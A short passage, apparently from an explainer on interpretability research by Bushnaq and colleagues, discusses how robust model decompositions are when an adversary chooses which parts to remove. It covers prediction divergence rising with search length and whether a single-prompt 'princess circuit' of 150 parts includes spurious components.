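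Even with this restriction, the result depends on how long the adversary searches. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice, such as deleting everything a model uses for biology and expecting it to behave normally on other subjects.

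The princess circuit came from a single prompt, so the adversary's choices apparently had to work only on that prompt. Some of the 150 parts may therefore be in the circuit only because the adversary could exploit their noise. Choosing one set of removals for many similar sentences would help separate those parts from the ones the original model uses.
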